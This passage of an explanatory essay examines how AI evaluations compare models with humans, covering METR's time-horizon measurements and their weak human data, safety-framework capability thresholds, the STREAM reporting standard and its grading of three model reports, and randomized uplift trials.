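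Such an error is quite possible, because the longest tasks have the weakest human data. METR's January account credits a colleague, Tom Cunningham, with pointing out that most of the longer tasks have no human times, so METR could be misjudging how much progress accelerated in 2025. ErnestScribbler raises the possibility that METR's stronger baseliners took on the harder tasks, which can't be checked with the public data. If they did, those tasks would look shorter than they are, and true growth would be faster than measured growth. Leaving out baseliners' failed attempts has a similar effect, while overestimating how long the longest tasks take has the opposite effect.

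Checks with other tasks give the trend some support. METR (2026) re-estimated 14 models with its enlarged task collection, and the new values generally fell within the old confidence intervals. METR also found exponential growth in other fields, although horizons for operating a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software. A critic quoted by Transformer, an AI news site, says these other trends aren't independent evidence, because many of them also rely on guessed human times. A trend that fits past data well may also not continue. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fits four growth curves to METR's data about equally well, but their forecasts differ widely.

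### When tasks become too long to time

The obvious remedy is to time more people on longer tasks, but that is expensive. METR's 2025 paper used more than 800 human attempts totaling 2,529 hours. In its January account, METR calls both writing the tasks and collecting the baselines "super expensive" and says the team did as little of either as a sound result allowed. Real work is also often less forgiving than METR's tasks. Kwa and colleagues say that few of the tasks punish a single mistake, partly because ones that did would have made baselines more expensive.

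The human time needed rises steeply with task length. METR would need eight people to time four successful attempts at a month-long task if half of the attempts succeeded. If all eight worked the full 167 hours, that one task would take about 1,340 hours, more than half of the human time behind the 2025 paper.

Meanwhile, the models' time horizons caught up with the length of METR's tasks. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report*, most of the original tasks had taken contractors 8 hours or less. A month later, Cotra (2026) wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, did not take the 12-hour estimate literally. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

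Some critics think the horizons were misleading well before that point. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with figures that OpenAI and Google published about their own research work. Naam derived these horizons from models' scores on a separate index of AI capability, not from METR's measurements. At 80% success, they are 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. If the companies measured task length by the time their own staff need, we would expect part of this gap, given the results of METR's experiment with contractors and maintainers. Still, a gap that large is a strong reason not to apply a benchmark horizon directly to a company's daily work.

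METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly...* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), was published on 20 November 2026. It tries to address both the length and the tidiness of the old tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review, the update adds much longer tasks, with estimates of how long they take people, and finds that some capabilities are still growing exponentially.

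The update also includes work that a program can't mark. In one test, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. In both tests people judge quality, which doesn't require anyone to spend a month on a task. But the results then depend on who the judges are, how much they agree and whether they know which work came from a model.

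## Human comparisons in safety reports and governance

Developers and regulators also compare AI with people to decide which safeguards a model needs. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have a safety framework with capability thresholds, levels of AI ability that trigger stronger security and tighter controls on release. Some thresholds refer directly to what a person can do. When McCaslin and colleagues published STREAM in August 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI both regarded a system as high risk if it could automate the work of a junior AI researcher or help a malicious novice develop biological or chemical weapons.

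A developer can't apply either threshold without knowing what a junior researcher or a novice can do. The term "junior researcher" doesn't specify how well the person knows the project, and METR found that skilled people new to a project can be far slower than those who know it.

The EU's AI Act partly avoids the problem of comparing models with people by presuming that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). Measuring computation requires no human participants, but it doesn't show what a model can do. The experts who led the drafting of the EU's *Safety & Security Chapter* warned that hundreds of models might exceed that threshold within a few years, and suggested exploring thresholds based on capability.

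The law already relies on capability tests in other ways. The AI Act requires evaluations of the most advanced models, and New York's RAISE Act and California's SB 53 require public reporting of safety evaluations (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, 2026). Companies and governments also base consequential release decisions partly on such tests, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

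### Errors in both directions

Suppose a developer adds safeguards whenever a model beats human experts on a test, and experts who try hard average 62%. A model that scores 58% would not trigger the safeguards. But if the developer pays the experts so little that they don't try hard and average only 50%, the same model appears to beat them, and the developer restricts it unnecessarily.

A bar can also be too high. If the developer tests only leading specialists on their own subjects, the specialists might average 75%. A model that scores 70% then looks safe, although it would outscore most of the experts a novice could consult.

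Which error is worse depends on how the developer uses the result. In one of STREAM's invented examples, a developer decides in advance that a score below 60%, the average for science undergraduates, is strong evidence that a model lacks a dangerous skill. A higher score only leads to more testing. A bar that is too low therefore wastes money on extra tests, but one that is too high may lead the developer to stop testing too early.

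### What STREAM asks developers to report

STREAM applies to model reports, the documents in which developers publish test results and safety findings. Its first version covers only benchmarks. After consulting 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies, McCaslin and colleagues settled on 28 criteria. A report gets half a point for meeting a criterion's minimum level and a full point for meeting the higher level.

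Five of the criteria concern baselines. Three apply when the developer compares the model with people, and two when it doesn't.

| Subject | Minimum | Also needed for full credit |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Number of people and their qualifications; for experts, their fields and their education or experience | How the developer recruited them, and anything likely to bias the sample |
| Human scores | Suitable summary statistics, such as an average | Uncertainty, reasons for the choice of statistics, and any important differences between the human and AI tests |
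| Test conditions | Time allowed and resources available | How the developer motivated people, how long they spent on a typical question, and any problems such as low effort |
| Reason for having no human baseline | A brief justification | Supporting details, such as expert advice or a rough cost |
| Alternative to a human baseline | Another way to interpret the model's score | Why the alternative is valid and useful, and its main uncertainties |

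STREAM's minimum levels don't require some of the most useful information. A report can earn half a point for human scores without giving a confidence interval, and half a point for test conditions without mentioning incentives. STREAM's fictional sample answer is much more detailed. In it, 15 experts earn $200 an hour plus bonuses for high scores, and 14 of them rate their own effort at 8 out of 10 or higher.

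All this information must appear in the model report, even if the benchmark's creators have published it elsewhere. If some of it is sensitive, the developer can share it with an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, and publish that body's confirmation.

STREAM measures the quality of a developer's reporting, not the quality of the test. A developer could earn full credit for a baseline of three unmotivated students by describing them honestly. McCaslin and colleagues refer readers to Wei and colleagues for advice on running a better study.

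### What three developers reported

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) compares the model reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro with STREAM. The three reports were among the most detailed of their time. The companies published them in spring 2025, before STREAM existed, so the comparison shows what they disclosed without its guidance.

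At least one report met the minimum for 16 of the 23 criteria in the overall comparison, and at least one earned full credit for eight. Scores for individual tests were much lower. OpenAI's report at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one test but only 8 of 22 for another. Anthropic's met at most 11 of 23 for any test, and Google DeepMind's at most 5 of 19. None of the three reports gave an example question, full details of how the developer elicited the model's performance, or concrete results that would have changed the safety conclusion.

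Google DeepMind's report had the clearest problem with baselines because it compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. Readers could see that the new model was somewhat better, but not whether it matched experts. When Reed and colleagues added published human scores, Gemini outscored experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three.

One of those human scores is not a fair comparison. On a virology test, the experts had to select every correct answer to each question, while Gemini only had to pick one, so the expert score is probably too low to compare with Gemini's. Reed and colleagues disclose this difference. In their paper, OpenAI's o3 scored 59% on the single-answer version and 44% on the harder one, which suggests how much the format could matter, although the two versions also had slightly different questions.

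OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind reported results on versions of the same test, but only OpenAI and Anthropic gave human scores, and only Google DeepMind gave labelled confidence intervals. Reed and colleagues suggest copying the human results from the paper that introduced the benchmark as an easy improvement. This works only if the developer uses the same version of the test, and it also copies any faults in the original baseline.

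All three authors had helped write STREAM, and they accepted that reasonable people could grade the reports differently. They sent their assessments to the companies' safety teams for comment. They thought model reports had become more detailed over time, and they called for similar studies of later releases. Their grades are a poor guide to what developers disclose in 2026.

### When developers have no human baseline

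STREAM allows for cases where a human baseline is infeasible because of high costs, legal limits or safety risks. In one invented example, export controls restrict who may see the questions, and approval for each participant would take 6 to 12 months.

Under STREAM, a baseline may also be considered uninformative, either because the tasks are trivially easy for people or because weaker models have already scored far above experts. The second reason depends on the quality of the earlier human data. If those experts were rushed or unmotivated, the claim that models far outperform experts may be wrong.

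If a developer has no human baseline and its model isn't among the most capable, STREAM allows it to interpret the model's score by showing that a stronger model scores higher. This makes sense if the stronger model has already been shown to be acceptably safe, because the weaker one is then probably safe too. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, describes such comparisons as common.

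The same reasoning doesn't work for a model that is better than its predecessors. If a developer accepts each release because it scores only five points more than the last, six releases add 30 points. McCaslin and colleagues call this a "ratcheting" effect. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) also warns that using existing models as the baseline could lead to exponential growth in risk.

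Another option is to have experts judge which scores are concerning. In STREAM's invented example, eight biosecurity specialists agree over three rounds of discussion that a score of 45% to 65% is moderately concerning and anything higher is highly concerning. Such limits don't rise automatically as models improve, but they depend on the experts' ability to predict what a test score means in practice.

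### Whether the person in the comparison already uses AI

Human baselines can also shift over time, because people increasingly use AI in their work. Many capability thresholds refer to AI increasing people's abilities or automating expert-level work without specifying whether the person in the comparison has AI assistance. Kelly, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) point out this ambiguity in *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, citing RAND's 2025 suggestions for rigorous evaluations.

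Suppose a junior researcher completes 40% of a set of tasks alone and 70% with last year's AI model. A new model that completes 60% by itself does better than the researcher alone but worse than the researcher with AI. Whether it has crossed the threshold depends on which comparison the developer meant, and the developer may never have specified that.

A baseline without AI stays fairly stable but, as with the accountants, may be out of date. A baseline with AI shows what the new model adds to existing tools, but that baseline rises whenever those tools improve. Each release could then seem to add little while novices with AI become steadily more capable. One expert interviewed by Paskov and colleagues called this a "boiling frog" problem. Reporting both comparisons would help, but it would require two groups of participants.

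### What trials of AI assistance measure

Randomized trials of AI assistance, often called human uplift studies, measure how much a model helps people, whereas a human baseline shows whether the model outperforms them. Researchers randomly assign some people to work with AI and others to work without it, often with ordinary internet search, and compare the two groups.

*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) proposes expressing the result as a ratio:

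U = performance with AI / performance without AI

For example, if novices complete 10% of tasks without AI and 30% with it, U is 3. Suppose experts complete 60% of the same tasks and the model alone completes 65%. The model outperforms the experts, but novices who use it do only half as well as the experts. The novices may not know what to ask, or may not recognise a good answer.

Reports should give the underlying scores alongside the ratio, U. A rise from 1% to 5% and a rise from 15% to 75% both give a U of 5, but only the second makes success likely. Poor motivation can also distort the ratio. If the group without AI loses interest and scores 7.5% instead of 10%, U rises from 3 to 4 even though the model is no more helpful.

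Results so far are mixed. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) describes controlled studies that found little evidence that AI helped people substantially beyond what the internet already provided. It also cites a 2026 study in which novices using AI were 4.16 times as accurate on computer-based tasks as novices with only the internet. The review suggests that AI may help much more with digital analysis than with physical laboratory work. Trials have spread to other risks, including cyberattacks. The UK AI Security Institute commissioned RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (2026) to study how AI affects non-experts.

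These trials are hard to run well. Paskov and colleagues interviewed 16 experts who have conducted them. Participants assigned to work without AI may secretly use it, and developers may update the model halfway through the study. Participants may also be new to AI and might improve greatly with six months of practice. A trial therefore measures how much the model helps people today, while a developer might want to know how much it could help them in a few years.

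Many trials are also too small to detect modest effects. Kelly, Chowdhury and colleagues recommend designing trials to detect an effect of 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations at a strict significance threshold of 0.005. With 80% power, that requires roughly 330 to 590 people in total. The studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed had a median of 110 participants, enough to detect an effect of about 0.7 standard deviations at the same threshold and power.

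Even a precise result may not show whether a model has crossed a threshold. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticises one developer for setting a threshold at "material uplift" to a non-expert without specifying how much uplift counts as material. Even if a trial established that U is 3, the developer would still have to decide whether 3 is too high.

### The EU Code and the paper's influence

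The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) offers developers a voluntary way to comply with the AI Act. Under its safety chapter, developers of the most advanced models define their own risk tiers, justify the level of risk they accept and carry out a full assessment before placing a model on the market. According to *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, an article on a third-party wiki, the evaluations the Code names include human uplift studies, benchmarks and red teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour.

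According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), the Code also requires developers to use state-of-the-art testing methods to avoid underestimating a model, and to match the abilities of people who might misuse it. Unless developers take similar care with human participants, following this rule favours the model in the comparison.

Anka Reuel, a co-author of Wei and colleagues' paper, was vice-chair of one of the working groups behind the Code's safety chapter. Her role alone doesn't show that the paper influenced the Code, and both appeared in July 2025.

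The paper's influence on STREAM is easier to document. McCaslin and colleagues cite the paper on sample sizes, recruitment, test design and incentives. But they also cite Cowley and Tedeschi for some of the same advice, and they based much of the standard on a 2024 checklist by Righetti, one of their co-authors. So the paper probably influenced the details of STREAM's baseline criteria more than the decision to include them.

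Wei and Paskov, who worked on the paper, also contributed to RAND's 2025 suggestions and the 2026 interview study, so the agreement of these two works with the paper is not independent support for it.
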